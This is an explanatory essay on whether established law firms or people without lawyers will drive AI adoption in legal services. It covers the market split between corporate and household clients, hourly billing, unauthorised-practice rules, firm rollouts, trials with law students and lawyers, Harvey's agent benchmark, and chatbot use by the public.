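# Where AI Adoption in Legal Services Will Come From: Established Law Firms or People Without Lawyers

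## The legal services market and the routes by which AI could enter it

Legal services are the advice, drafting and courtroom representation that people and organisations get from lawyers and, within limits, from other providers. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI systems that write fluent text have begun to do parts of this work, such as summarising contracts, searching case law, drafting letters, and answering questions about evictions and wills. Lawyers, investors and scholars disagree about whose use of these systems will matter most. Some expect established law firms to lead, since they already have the clients, the money and the licences. Others expect the lead to come from people who take their legal problems to a chatbot because they have no lawyer, from new kinds of law firm, or from companies' in-house lawyers. Sceptics expect little change from anyone until the rules and the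 courts change. Most of the evidence on this question, including the figures that follow, comes from the United States.

### Two halves of one market

American legal businesses took in about $447 billion in 2025, the sum of four quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5411* (5411 is the Bureau's code for legal services). Companies paid about $295 billion of that, or 66%, according to the Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411*. The household figures have gaps, but households paid $32.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025, 31% of that quarter's total, according to the Bureau's *Revenue from Households for 5411*.

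These two groups of clients mostly hire different lawyers. Large firms, or "BigLaw", serve companies. Solo practitioners and small practices serve individuals and very small businesses, a sector that researchers call "PeopleLaw". The idea of two "hemispheres" goes back to a study of Chicago lawyers in 1975, when the city's bar was split about evenly between them. Henderson's *Legal Market Landscape Report* (2024), written for the State Bar of California, found that individuals' share of national legal receipts fell from 52.2% in 1972 to 25.4% in 2017. The U.S. Census Bureau's quarterly survey comes within about two points of the 2017 figure, but it shows the household share rising from 16% in 2004. The present share, somewhere between a quarter and a third, is more certain than the trend. The gap in spending per client is clear: Henderson estimated that in 2022 law firms took in $280 per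 American and $87 million per Fortune 500 company.

Average hourly rates at the largest American law firms are about three times those at small practices. At the Am Law 100, the hundred American firms with the highest revenue, the average lawyer's standard rate passed $1,000 an hour in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). Lawyers at the other large and midsize firms in its sample averaged about $600. A few partners charge far more, and *The scrambled competitive map* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) describes rates climbing past $4,000. In small practices the average is about $362, according to the 2026 figure in Clio's *How much should I charge as a lawyer?*. Clio sells practice-management software, mostly to small firms, and takes the figure from its own users. The State Bar of Michigan, which has no such product to sell, reports similar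 rates. Its *2026 Economics of Law Short Report Now Available* (2026) gives a median of $283 for lawyers in their first two years and an average of $384 for those with 26 to 35 years of experience.

A small-firm lawyer charging $362 an hour does not get rich, because finding clients, administration and chasing payment take up most of the day. The average firm in Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025) collected payment for only about 2.4 hours out of eight, which at that rate is roughly $870 a day before rent and staff. The median solo lawyer in the same data brought in $83,219 in 2024. By comparison, Kirkland & Ellis, the highest-grossing law firm in the world, makes about $11 million in profit per partner. Lawyers for ordinary people are therefore both unaffordable and modestly paid. Henderson attributes this to "cost disease", in which work that depends on human hours becomes relatively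 more expensive as other goods get cheaper to produce. That is much of the reason people have high hopes for AI in this part of the market.

Low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil (non-criminal) legal problems that affected them, according to *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap* (2022) from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid across the country. The corporation's previous estimate, in its *2017 Justice Gap Report*, was 86%. Americans have no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, so someone can lose a home or a custody dispute without ever having spoken to a lawyer.

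Cost explains much of this, but not all. *The Justice Gap Report* (Legal Services Corporation, 2022), based on a survey of about 5,000 adults, found that 53% of low-income respondents doubted they could find a lawyer they could afford. But among those who had not sought help for some problem, fewer than half (46%) gave cost as a reason. Some people never recognise that their problem is a legal one, so cheaper lawyers would not lead them to one.

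### How lawyers charge, and who may practise

Most lawyers for companies bill by the hour, so the client pays for the time worked, whatever it produces. Thomson Reuters finds that 90% of the spending in its legal-billing data is still billed at standard hourly rates, the dominant arrangement since the 1950s. Small practices are more mixed. Half of solo practitioners and 43% of small firms bill only by the hour, according to Law360 Canada's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*. Hourly billing makes AI awkward for a firm. If a brief that took ten hours now takes five, the bill halves unless the firm doubles its rate. Under a fixed fee, the firm would keep the saving.

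Legal work is also what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. A client who wins a lawsuit, for example, cannot easily tell whether the lawyer's work or the facts of the case decided it. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that clients therefore rely on proxies such as the prestige of a lawyer's law school, which favours firms with established names. Roberts and Wilkins think large corporate clients may avoid this problem by using data from their many past matters to see which firms get results. A person with one divorce has no such data, and can judge a chatbot's advice no better than a lawyer's.

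State rules on the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) forbid anyone without a licence from applying legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances. In some states a breach is a felony. A website may explain how eviction works, but telling a tenant which defence to plead may amount to unauthorised practice. Companies that sell to the public therefore keep to general information and form preparation, as Henderson explains, while companies that sell to law firms can go much further because a licensed lawyer supervises the output. Investors have put about twenty times as much money into legal technology for organisations as for consumers. It remains unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot breaks the rules when it answers a legal question.

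Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, bars nonlawyers from owning law firms or sharing their fees. Firms under this rule therefore cannot sell shares to outside investors to pay for technology, and software companies cannot buy them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whose argument Curl and colleagues take up, blames such rules for much of the waste in small practices. She estimates that large businesses with shared billing, marketing and customer service could provide legal help for $30 to $50 an hour, compared with the roughly $260 that small firms charged. No such business has tested that estimate at scale in most of the country, though Arizona has dropped the restriction and Utah waives it for some providers.

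### Who decides to use AI

AI can enter this market by several routes, and what separates them is who makes the decision.

In top-down adoption, a firm's leaders choose a tool, pay for it and roll it out to their staff. Roberts and Wilkins write that Freshfields, a large international firm, has given 5,700 users across 33 offices access to Anthropic's Claude, and that Kirkland is reportedly spending about $500 million to build its own AI.

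Lawyers also use chatbots on their own initiative, before their firm has made any decision about AI. In a Clio survey described in 2Civility's article *Future Law*, 53% of legal professionals said that their firm had no AI policy or that they knew of none. The share using AI built for law fell from 58% in 2024 to 40%, which suggests a drift towards tools like ChatGPT that anyone can open in a browser. In a solo practice, this is no different from top-down adoption, because the lawyer using the tool would also set the policy.

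People without lawyers can take their problems to a general-purpose chatbot. Some are self-represented (or "pro se") litigants, who go to court alone; others only want an answer to a question, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit. *Lawtech* (2023), a book chapter on the American and British markets published within months of ChatGPT's release, identified two obstacles to technology in PeopleLaw. Small practices cannot spread the fixed cost of automation over enough cases, and any software that replaces a lawyer must translate between everyday speech and legal language. Chatbots remove much of the second obstacle because users can describe a problem in their own words and ask again if they don't understand the answer. Nearly one in four American adults has asked AI a legal question, according to Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026).

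The remaining routes, new providers and corporate legal departments, both take business from established firms. An AI-native law firm uses AI for most of its routine work from the start, and its lawyers check the results. Covenant, for instance, has six lawyers who review the agreements investors sign when they put money into private funds, at about 90% below the traditional price. A corporate legal department, made up of lawyers the company employs, can use AI to do work it once sent to an outside firm.

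Writers use "bottom-up" both for lawyers who start using chatbots on their own initiative and for people without lawyers. Neither group is following a plan from above, but they have little else in common, because the lawyer can check the answer, is licensed to act on it and bills somebody for the result. Below, "bottom-up" means people without lawyers unless otherwise specified.

### Three things to measure

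A good deal of the disagreement about who leads comes from people counting different things. The easiest thing to count is users. In Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*, 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms use AI for legal work. (Clio sells AI to such firms, so the usage figures deserve some caution.)

How much legal work AI does is a separate question, and a much harder one to answer. A lawyer counts as a user whether they ask a chatbot for a better word or have it draft a whole brief, as does a person without a lawyer who asks one question about parking fines or relies on a chatbot's advice for an entire lawsuit.

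AI's effect can also be measured by price and access, meaning whether legal help costs less and whether it reaches people who previously went without. Clio found that 86% of solo practitioners and 78% of small firms had not changed their pricing in response to AI. In the same survey, then, most firms use the technology, but most clients face the same prices as before. Transformation here means a lasting change in who provides legal help, what it costs or who receives it, so counts of users cannot establish it.

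Curl and colleagues draw a related distinction between inputs (hours, tools), outputs (briefs, contracts) and outcomes (a dispute settled, a deal closed). Clients want outcomes. If AI lets both sides of a lawsuit file twice as many motions, output rises but neither client is better off.

Revenue is also a poor guide, at least to bottom-up adoption. If a tenant who would never have hired a lawyer gets good advice from a free chatbot, the $447 billion figure doesn't change. Access to legal help could therefore change greatly without showing up in market statistics.

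### A debt case and a merger

Suppose a company that buys old debts sues a woman in New York for $3,000 on a forgotten credit card. Curl and colleagues report that debt collection suits in the United States rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and that more than 70% of defendants lose by default, meaning they never respond. New York offers a form on which she can respond by ticking boxes, but one of the boxes is "laches", a defence that the other side waited unreasonably long to sue. A lawyer could explain the term in a minute, but ten hours of a lawyer's time at $320 an hour, the average for collection and debt work in Clio's data, would cost more than the debt.

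If law firms adopt AI, whether their leaders or their lawyers make the choice, she gains nothing directly, because she has no law firm. The debt buyer has one, and AI may help it file more suits at lower cost. If she used a chatbot herself, it could tell her that the envelope contains a lawsuit with a deadline, ask when she last made a payment, and explain which boxes might apply. That could turn a certain loss into a contested case, provided the answers are right, though the chatbot cannot represent her in court. A new provider could offer the same help at a low fixed fee, with a lawyer checking it. A non-profit could offer it free, but doing so without lawyers would risk breaking UPL rules. Upsolve, which trained volunteers to help people with this form, won a court order protecting it but lost the order on appeal.

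When a manufacturer wants to buy a smaller competitor, both companies have lawyers. The buyer's outside firm reads the target's contracts for terms that could cause trouble, such as clauses that let a supplier end the contract if the company is sold. It then negotiates the merger agreement. These agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

Top-down adoption speeds up contract review. *Lawtech* describes large firms training software for this work before chatbots arrived, and newer systems can also do more of the drafting. Under hourly billing, the client saves money only if the firm neither raises its rate nor fills the spare hours with more work. An associate who secretly pastes clauses into a public chatbot will finish sooner but may expose the client's confidential information, and the client will probably notice neither. Bottom-up adoption has little effect on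 the deal because everyone in it has a lawyer. The price is most likely to fall if the buyer's own legal department reviews the contracts, or hands them to an AI-native firm for a fixed fee, and pays the outside firm only to negotiate. The buyer would then spend less and the outside firm would lose work, but access to legal services would not change, because the buyer could already afford a lawyer.

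## The case that established law firms will lead

People who expect established firms to lead point to the harm a wrong legal answer can do. A chatbot writes just as fluently when it invents a precedent or overlooks a clause as when it gets the law right, and a client who relies on it can lose a lawsuit. They expect clients to want somebody who will trace each answer to a real source, keep their papers confidential and pay for mistakes. Law firms already do these things and have the clients, and the larger ones can afford to buy or build the software they need.

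Lawyers and technology directors at large British firms make this case in LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026). Gerrit Beckhaus, a Freshfields partner, says that a qualified lawyer "must remain accountable for the work product". Tony Randle of Shoosmiths wants firms to be able to retrace every step from source to answer, because a mistake could bring a negligence claim or court sanctions. An unnamed associate at a large firm says clients have only general AI tools, which lack the controls that would make them reliable. In the survey behind these interviews, 77% of respondents said AI was causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law. Both lawyers and LexisNexis, which sells legal databases and AI that draws on them, have an interest in that conclusion.

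Some firms also expect an advantage from their own files, because rivals can license the same AI model but don't have their records of past deals and disputes. In Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age*, Nicole Bradick of the legal services company Factor says that internal data will be the only thing that sets firms apart in future. Fried Frank, for example, is building tools on its long history of well-structured data. The advantage seems plausible for specialised work such as setting up investment funds, where a firm may have hundreds of similar agreements on file. It is less convincing for an ordinary lease or supply contract, since examples of those are easy to find.

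### The mainframe argument

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the general version of this case in *Enterprise Philosophy and the First Wave of AI* (2024), arguing that AI will enter big companies the way mainframe computers did. Around 1970, Bank of America was moving its bookkeeping from rooms full of clerks onto computers, and most large American companies soon followed. Executives made that choice, and it didn't matter whether the clerks liked computers, because the computers took over their jobs. Personal computers spread differently, because they helped employees who took the initiative, such as those who ran VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet, on an Apple II. Most of their colleagues used a computer only when they had to.

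Thompson thought most employees in 2024 felt about AI the way office workers in the 1980s felt about PCs. If so, companies that gave everyone an AI assistant and hoped they would change their habits would be disappointed. Executives would gain more from agents, AI systems that carry out a job on their own. They would install these agents through projects that take years and pay for themselves by replacing staff. Mass consumer use would mostly not come until a generation had grown up with AI.

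Kirkland's plans fit the first half of this forecast. Thompson was most interested in Palantir, whose software connects an organisation's scattered data so that other programs can use it, and in 2026 Kirkland partnered with Palantir on its AI platform. The second half has been less accurate, since nearly one in four American adults has already asked AI a legal question.

The comparison with a bank also fits law firms less well. Bank executives didn't keep the ledgers, so the mainframe changed other people's jobs. Law-firm partners own the business but also do much of its most valuable work, and under hourly billing they sell the hours of the staff they would replace. They therefore have more reason than bank executives to prefer tools that help lawyers over agents that replace them. Thompson may be right that the decision comes from the top but wrong about what law-firm partners will decide.

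### How far firms have gone

Almost every large firm now reports some use of AI. LexisNexis surveyed 543 British legal professionals in mid-2026 and put adoption at 94%, but it is a vendor, and its sample included in-house lawyers, barristers and academics as well as law firms. Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, reports on a survey by the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) of more than 500 member firms in a dozen countries. In that survey, 94% of firms said they were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier. Firms that join a legal technology association are probably keener on technology than most, and the figure includes firms that are only exploring AI.

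The same survey is some evidence against the claim that lawyers need specialist tools. The most common product was Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant that 76% of firms were using or exploring. Harvey and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which are both built for lawyers, and the general-purpose Claude were each at about 44%. Among firms with 700 or more lawyers, 84% were using or exploring Harvey, compared with 22% of firms with fewer than 50. These small firms were about twice as likely to name Claude as Harvey. CoCounsel was almost as common in the small firms (40%) as in the largest (43%).

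Adoption figures are lower when the question is stricter. Best Lawyers, which publishes rankings of law firms, asked American firms whether they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers said yes, up from 11% a year earlier. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%. Each firm decided for itself what "fully" meant, but the rise is steep, and the larger firms are well ahead.

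Addleshaw Goddard, a London-based firm, is giving Harvey's chatbot to more than 3,400 lawyers and business staff, compared with Freshfields' 5,700 users, according to Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption*. Kirkland is investing much more. It plans to spend its $500 million over three to four years, starting with about $100 million in 2026, and to fund it from annual revenue of about $10.6 billion, according to Thomson Reuters' *The AI Law Professor*. This year's spending is therefore about 1% of revenue, a share that many rivals could afford even though few could match the dollar amount.

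Kirkland's AI and innovation team has more than 180 engineers and data scientists, the firm's spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland's $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026). More than 250 of the firm's lawyers, about 100 of them equity partners, are also working on the project. The first tool from the Palantir partnership manages parts of the firm's private funds practice. Kirkland designed the platform so that it can switch to a better AI model, if one appears, without rebuilding. It gave Bloomberg no target for the return on its money and didn't say what would make it reconsider if cheap tools caught up. These figures all come from the firm and show that it takes AI seriously, but Kirkland reported no results.

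The other large firms disagree about what to do with such tools. Kirkland stresses exclusivity, while A&O Shearman plans to sell its tools to other firms. If A&O Shearman's approach catches on, smaller firms could pay to use the leading firms' methods, and the advantage of owning them would shrink.

### A contract review from upload to sign-off

Contract review shows where AI saves a firm time and where it doesn't. Harvey has published the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of test assignments for AI agents. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one assignment, based on the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. The file contains eight important contracts, an annual report, a deferred compensation plan and other papers. The agent must find the change-of-control clauses (those that take effect if the company changes hands), assess the risk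 to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents.

In a real deal, an associate would first upload the documents to a system the firm had cleared for confidential material. That clearance is part of what the firm offers. When LexisNexis asked what mattered in choosing a technology supplier, 59% named strong privacy and security standards, the most common answer.

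*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), Harvey's own account of its first tests, lists six things the agent can do: open a document, search the file, run code, write, check a draft and edit it. The best model at the time took about 22 minutes per task. Agents typically read the file, ran some analysis and wrote a draft, and in a smaller share of runs they went back to check and revise it. Runs that included a revision after checking had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, and runs that skipped review had rates 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model passed only 7.1% of tasks, but they are correlations, and stronger models may simply revise more.

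Most of the time saved comes at this stage, because the agent replaces the associate's first read and first draft. The associate still has to check the memo, and how long that takes depends on whether each statement comes with the passage it rests on. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on a similar task, having 66 law students check debt-collection files, averaging about 55 pages, against a list of legal requirements. Students whose AI tool cited quotes and tables from the file were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than students without it. The largest gains came where students would otherwise have had to search many documents. In an earlier experiment they describe, with 206 law students, AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality,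 while AI summaries of the complaint saved no time and did not improve quality. A memo that only summarises the Crestview contracts would therefore leave the associate with much of the original reading to do.

A clause the agent missed is harder to catch, because there is no citation to click on. The associate can reread the contracts, which loses much of the time saved, or rely on the tool's record. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that lawyers have no figures on where a particular tool tends to fail at a particular task. A lawyer can therefore certify that a review took place without anyone knowing whether it would have caught the error.

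Finally, a partner reads the memo, decides whether a customer's right to cancel should lower the price or delay the signing, and issues the advice in the firm's name. AI does little to shorten this step, because the decision depends on what the client wants and how hard the other side will negotiate, and the firm is liable for the result.

So checking takes up a growing share of the hours that remain. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) covers research in which 35% of respondents said that easier verification would do most to increase their use of AI, while 21% chose better accuracy. Only 6% insisted on perfect accuracy before using a tool at all. Those who back established firms can take this as support, because clients would still need a lawyer to do the checking, although not necessarily one at an established firm.

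### Trials of lawyers working with AI

Randomised trials, unlike surveys, can show whether AI improves lawyers' work. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and graded the results blind. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

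The next generation of tools raised quality too. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) asked 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan to complete six assignments, some without AI and others with either o1-preview or Vincent AI. o1-preview is an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, and Vincent AI is a legal tool that looks up sources and writes from them. According to the 2025 working paper, covered in detail in LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), quality rose on four of the six assignments by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Both tools cut the time spent on five of the six by 12% to 37%. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study, and the makers of both tools provided free access.

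In those results, work done with Vincent AI contained 3 invented facts or sources in total, against 11 with o1-preview, which supports the claim that legal sources make AI safer. But o1-preview, a general-purpose model without those sources, improved the quality of the work more. Neither tool improved quality on the only transactional assignment, drafting a non-disclosure agreement, although transactions are a large part of what big firms do. Both tools date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the pattern matters more than the size of the effects.

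The best evidence on practising lawyers, as opposed to students, comes from a trial dated October 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing which lawyers had the AI assistant. Access to it raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. A gain of that size would move a median draft to about the 64th percentile, which is worthwhile but modest, and it hardly grew with practice. Only 91 of the lawyers completed the trial, and those who dropped out may have liked the tool less.

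When the patent lawyers later worked without AI, the improvement in their judgement was concentrated among the experienced ones. That favours firms with many senior lawyers, but it is less encouraging for their juniors, who still have to gain experience. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a University of Minnesota trial with about 100 law students. Students who had used AI to pull together their source materials did that work 50% to 70% better than the others, and then also wrote a better analysis without it. When everyone used AI to revise their memos at the end, weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse, so a partner who runs every associate's finished memo through AI could be spoiling the best of them.

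### Whole assignments without a lawyer

Unlike the trials, which measure people working with AI, Harvey's benchmark measures how often an agent can finish an assignment alone. Its grading is strict, so an agent that misses one of the Crestview memo's 57 criteria fails the whole task. Grupen and colleagues report that the best model in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. By November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version run by an outside evaluation company, with 27.08%.

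| Model | Run by | Tasks fully passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Harvey, May 2026 | 7.1% | $50.90 | 22 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vals AI, Nov 2026 | 27.1% | $10.55 | 29 min |
| Muse Ember | Vals AI, Nov 2026 | 25.0% | $0.12 | 6 min |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Vals AI, Nov 2026 | 16.3% | $7.33 | 50 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vals AI, Nov 2026 | 9.2% | $21.81 | 58 min |

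The two runs are not strictly comparable. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy, and Vals AI fixed faults in the software that runs the agents, such as failures when a model had too much text to hold. The impossible criteria explain little of the rise. Even if they had affected 17 separate tasks out of 120 in May, correcting for them would raise 7.1% only to about 8.3%. The software fixes could account for more. Still, a near-quadrupling in six months, at a fifth of the cost, is too large for these changes alone to explain.

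Gemini 4 Argon also met 96.3% of the individual criteria. At that rate, a memo graded on 57 criteria would miss about two, and some of those misses might concern structure rather than law, since the criteria cover both. An associate who doesn't know which two were missed still has to review the whole memo, so a 96% score saves less time than it might suggest. Two AI models do the grading, and neither Harvey's results nor Vals AI's include a score for human lawyers. An associate under deadline might not meet all 57 criteria either.

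Gemini 4 Argon's price of $10.55 would buy less than a minute of the average Am Law 100 lawyer's time at standard rates, so nearly all the cost of an AI-assisted review is the cost of the lawyer who checks it. That lawyer is essential as long as agents fail most tasks by a criterion or two. If agents come to pass nearly all tasks, clients will have less reason to pay a firm for checking, and the firm's case for being hired will rest on the liability it accepts and its judgement.

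### A licence is not use

One objection to the figures for law firms is that they mostly measure what firms have bought. ILTA surveys firms, so a firm that has enabled Copilot for every lawyer can report full deployment even if half of them never open it.

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, another could choose to use a chatbot, and a third had the same choice plus about ten minutes of training. Only 26% of the students with untrained access used the chatbot, and that group as a whole scored no better than the group without AI. Compared with untrained access, training raised use to 41% and grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade. This gives some support to the case for established firms, because a firm can require its lawyers to take ten minutes of training and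 nobody can require a tenant to do so, although most of the trained students still didn't use the chatbot.

Firms know little about how their own lawyers use AI. They are rolling it out faster than they can measure changes in lawyers' behaviour, according to research by the legal training company BARBRI in LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026). BARBRI sells a remedy, so it has reason to describe the problem as serious. Chambers' *AI in law firms* points the same way, since associates at top American firms rate their firms' AI training and leadership more highly than their own confidence in using AI.

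Using AI doesn't guarantee large gains, either. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026) reports that in a Deloitte survey of 25,000 British employees, most used AI at work and the majority saw very small gains. Law may well be different, since lawyers spend so much of their day reading and drafting, and the trials found gains on both. LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) reports that 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms told LexisNexis they were completely dependent on AI to do their work. A firm's average can obscure the difference between a few lawyers who use AI for everything and many who hardly use it.

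Thompson anticipated this objection. He thought the difficulty with Microsoft's $30-a-month Copilot licences was getting employees to change how they work, which is much harder than selling them software. He proposed building AI into the work itself, so that adoption doesn't depend on employees' enthusiasm. By that standard, a chatbot for 3,400 people is the weaker kind of top-down adoption, and Kirkland's tool for running parts of its funds practice is closer to what he had in mind.

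### Lawyers who start before their firm does

The other objection is that firms' leaders are following their own staff. Thompson concedes that employees with initiative were already using other AI tools before Copilot came out. The same has probably happened in law, where about half of legal professionals either work at a firm with no AI policy or don't know of one. Blake reports that only 26% of solo practitioners have a clear policy for using AI on client matters, compared with 95% of firms with 150 or more lawyers.

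Unofficial use is hard to count, because lawyers who paste client documents into a personal chatbot account have good reason not to mention it, but there are indirect signs of it. When ILTA asked firms for their three biggest security challenges, generative AI appeared on the list for the first time and ranked second, behind "user behaviour" and ahead of malware, Ambrogi writes. User behaviour also covers older failings, such as opening a fraudulent email, so its ranking doesn't measure secret chatbot use. Claude and ChatGPT were also among the products that firms most often said they were testing, and some of those firms are presumably catching up with what their lawyers already do.

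If so, the objection weakens Thompson's account more than the case for established firms. He predicted that executives would impose AI on reluctant workers, and a lawyer who starts using AI on their own is neither reluctant nor following orders. But the client, the fee and the responsibility stay with the firm either way. The objection does weaken the firms' promise of confidentiality, which is one of the main things they say a client can't get elsewhere. In the LexisNexis survey, 53% of respondents were worried about leaks of confidential data. Giving every lawyer an approved tool is partly a way to stop those leaks, and a firm that buys one for that reason may add to the adoption figures without changing how much AI its lawyers use.

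## The case that people without lawyers will lead

Before a law firm can use AI, it has to approve a system for confidential files, train its lawyers and decide what to charge for work that now takes less time. Someone who has just received an eviction notice can open a free chatbot on their phone and type a question without doing any of this. Most people with a legal problem never hire a lawyer, so a chatbot can be useful to them even if it is worse than a law firm, as long as it is better than searching the web or ignoring the problem.

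Price is only part of the argument, because a cheaper lawyer doesn't help people who don't realise their problem is a legal one. These people can ask a chatbot why their last pay cheque was short and learn that their employer may have broken the law. Disruptive innovations also often start with customers who bought nothing before.

### Individuals before institutions

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, made the general version of this argument in *Power to the people* (2025). He wrote that new technologies, such as electricity, computers, flight and GPS, usually start with governments or armed forces, then spread to companies and finally to individuals. That order makes sense when a technology is scarce, expensive and hard to use. Language models spread in the opposite direction. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when he wrote, and he thought ordinary people were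 getting more out of it than companies or governments were.

Ben Thompson, who compares AI to mainframes, starts from the same history as Karpathy. Thompson expects AI to spread from the top down too, while Karpathy thinks chatbots have already broken that pattern.

Karpathy's main reason is that a language model covers nearly every subject, but shallowly and with mistakes. An organisation already employs engineers, marketers and lawyers, so the model makes it a bit better at things it could already do. An individual is an expert in one subject at most, so the model lets them do things they couldn't do before, and reading legal documents is one of his examples. He adds that organisations are slow to change and have to deal with old software, security rules and legal risks.

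The main reason fits law well, since a tenant who knows no law gains far more from a middling knowledge of housing law than a firm with its own housing specialists does. The point about risk fits less well. Karpathy writes that an employee might be "one disastrous hallucination away from losing" their job (a hallucination is something the model makes up). But a tenant who gets the law wrong can lose their home, and unlike a hobbyist building an app, the tenant has an opponent who gains from every mistake. People without lawyers can start sooner than firms partly because nobody stops them, even though errors can do them serious harm.

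The argument also depends on everyone having much the same model. Karpathy pointed out that in 2025 Bill Gates couldn't buy a better ChatGPT than everybody else used. He expected that to change if extra money started to buy much better answers, for example by letting a model work for longer or by combining several. Training small models to imitate large ones tends to narrow the gap. In legal work the gap still looks small. On the November run of Harvey's benchmark, a model that cost about a ninetieth as much as the leader passed almost as many assignments. Firms do have other advantages that the public lacks, such as databases of real cases, an approved place to put confidential files and a lawyer who reads the result.

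### Susskind's comparison with medicine

Richard Susskind, a British author who has written about computers and law for decades, makes the argument about law in particular. In Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ’s tech adviser as he predicts AI future*, he predicts that people will feel AI's real long-term impact when it lets those who aren't lawyers conduct many of their own affairs. (The LCJ is the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales.)

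Susskind points out in Legal Cheek's *Generative AI won’t disrupt law until late 2020s and beyond, says Susskind* that most commentary on legal AI is about lawyers and judges, whereas people don't mainly discuss a new drug in terms of what it means for doctors. In Legal Futures' *Susskind: AI could crack the problem of unmet legal need*, he adds that medicine may gain most from preventing illness rather than from robot surgeons, and law may gain most from avoiding disputes, or settling them online, rather than from machines that do a lawyer's work.

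Chatbots could matter most in disputes that never become cases. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each ask a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit because of a worn carpet. They may settle by email if both get the same correct answer, but a lawsuit becomes more likely if each gets an answer that favors their own side. Surveys of how many people use chatbots don't measure which outcome is more common.

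Susskind calls forecasts of a transformed profession within two years hugely exaggerated in Legal Futures' *Susskind: Lawyers wrong to think technology cannot replace them*, but thinks people grossly understate what will happen in the 2030s and 2040s. He expects a series of breakthroughs rather than one sudden revolution, and says in Legal IT Insider's *The market will show no loyalty to the traditional way of working* that the way people seek legal help will look very different by the end of this decade. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can show whether that change has started, but not how far it will go.

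### How many people ask, and about what

The British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Almost half (1,428) had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 16.3% of those (233) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

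The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they were probably more comfortable online than the average adult. That would make 16.3% too high. But some of the disputes dated back to late 2023 or early 2024, when fewer people used chatbots, so the share could well be higher for disputes that begin today.

American figures are higher but less reliable. About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). If Clio is right that nearly one in four adults has asked AI a legal question, then about half of chatbot users have done so, which is plausible if minor questions count, such as one about a parking fine. *Survey: 65% Use AI Legal Advice*, from the transcription company Rev, puts the share of Americans who have used a chatbot for legal purposes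 at 65%. That can't be true of the whole country if only half of adults use chatbots, so Rev's sample was probably unrepresentative.

The British and American numbers conflict less than they seem to. The 233 chatbot users in the British survey are only 7% of its respondents, but that survey covered disputes, whereas Clio's figure covers any legal question. Many people have legal questions that involve no dispute, such as whether they need a will.

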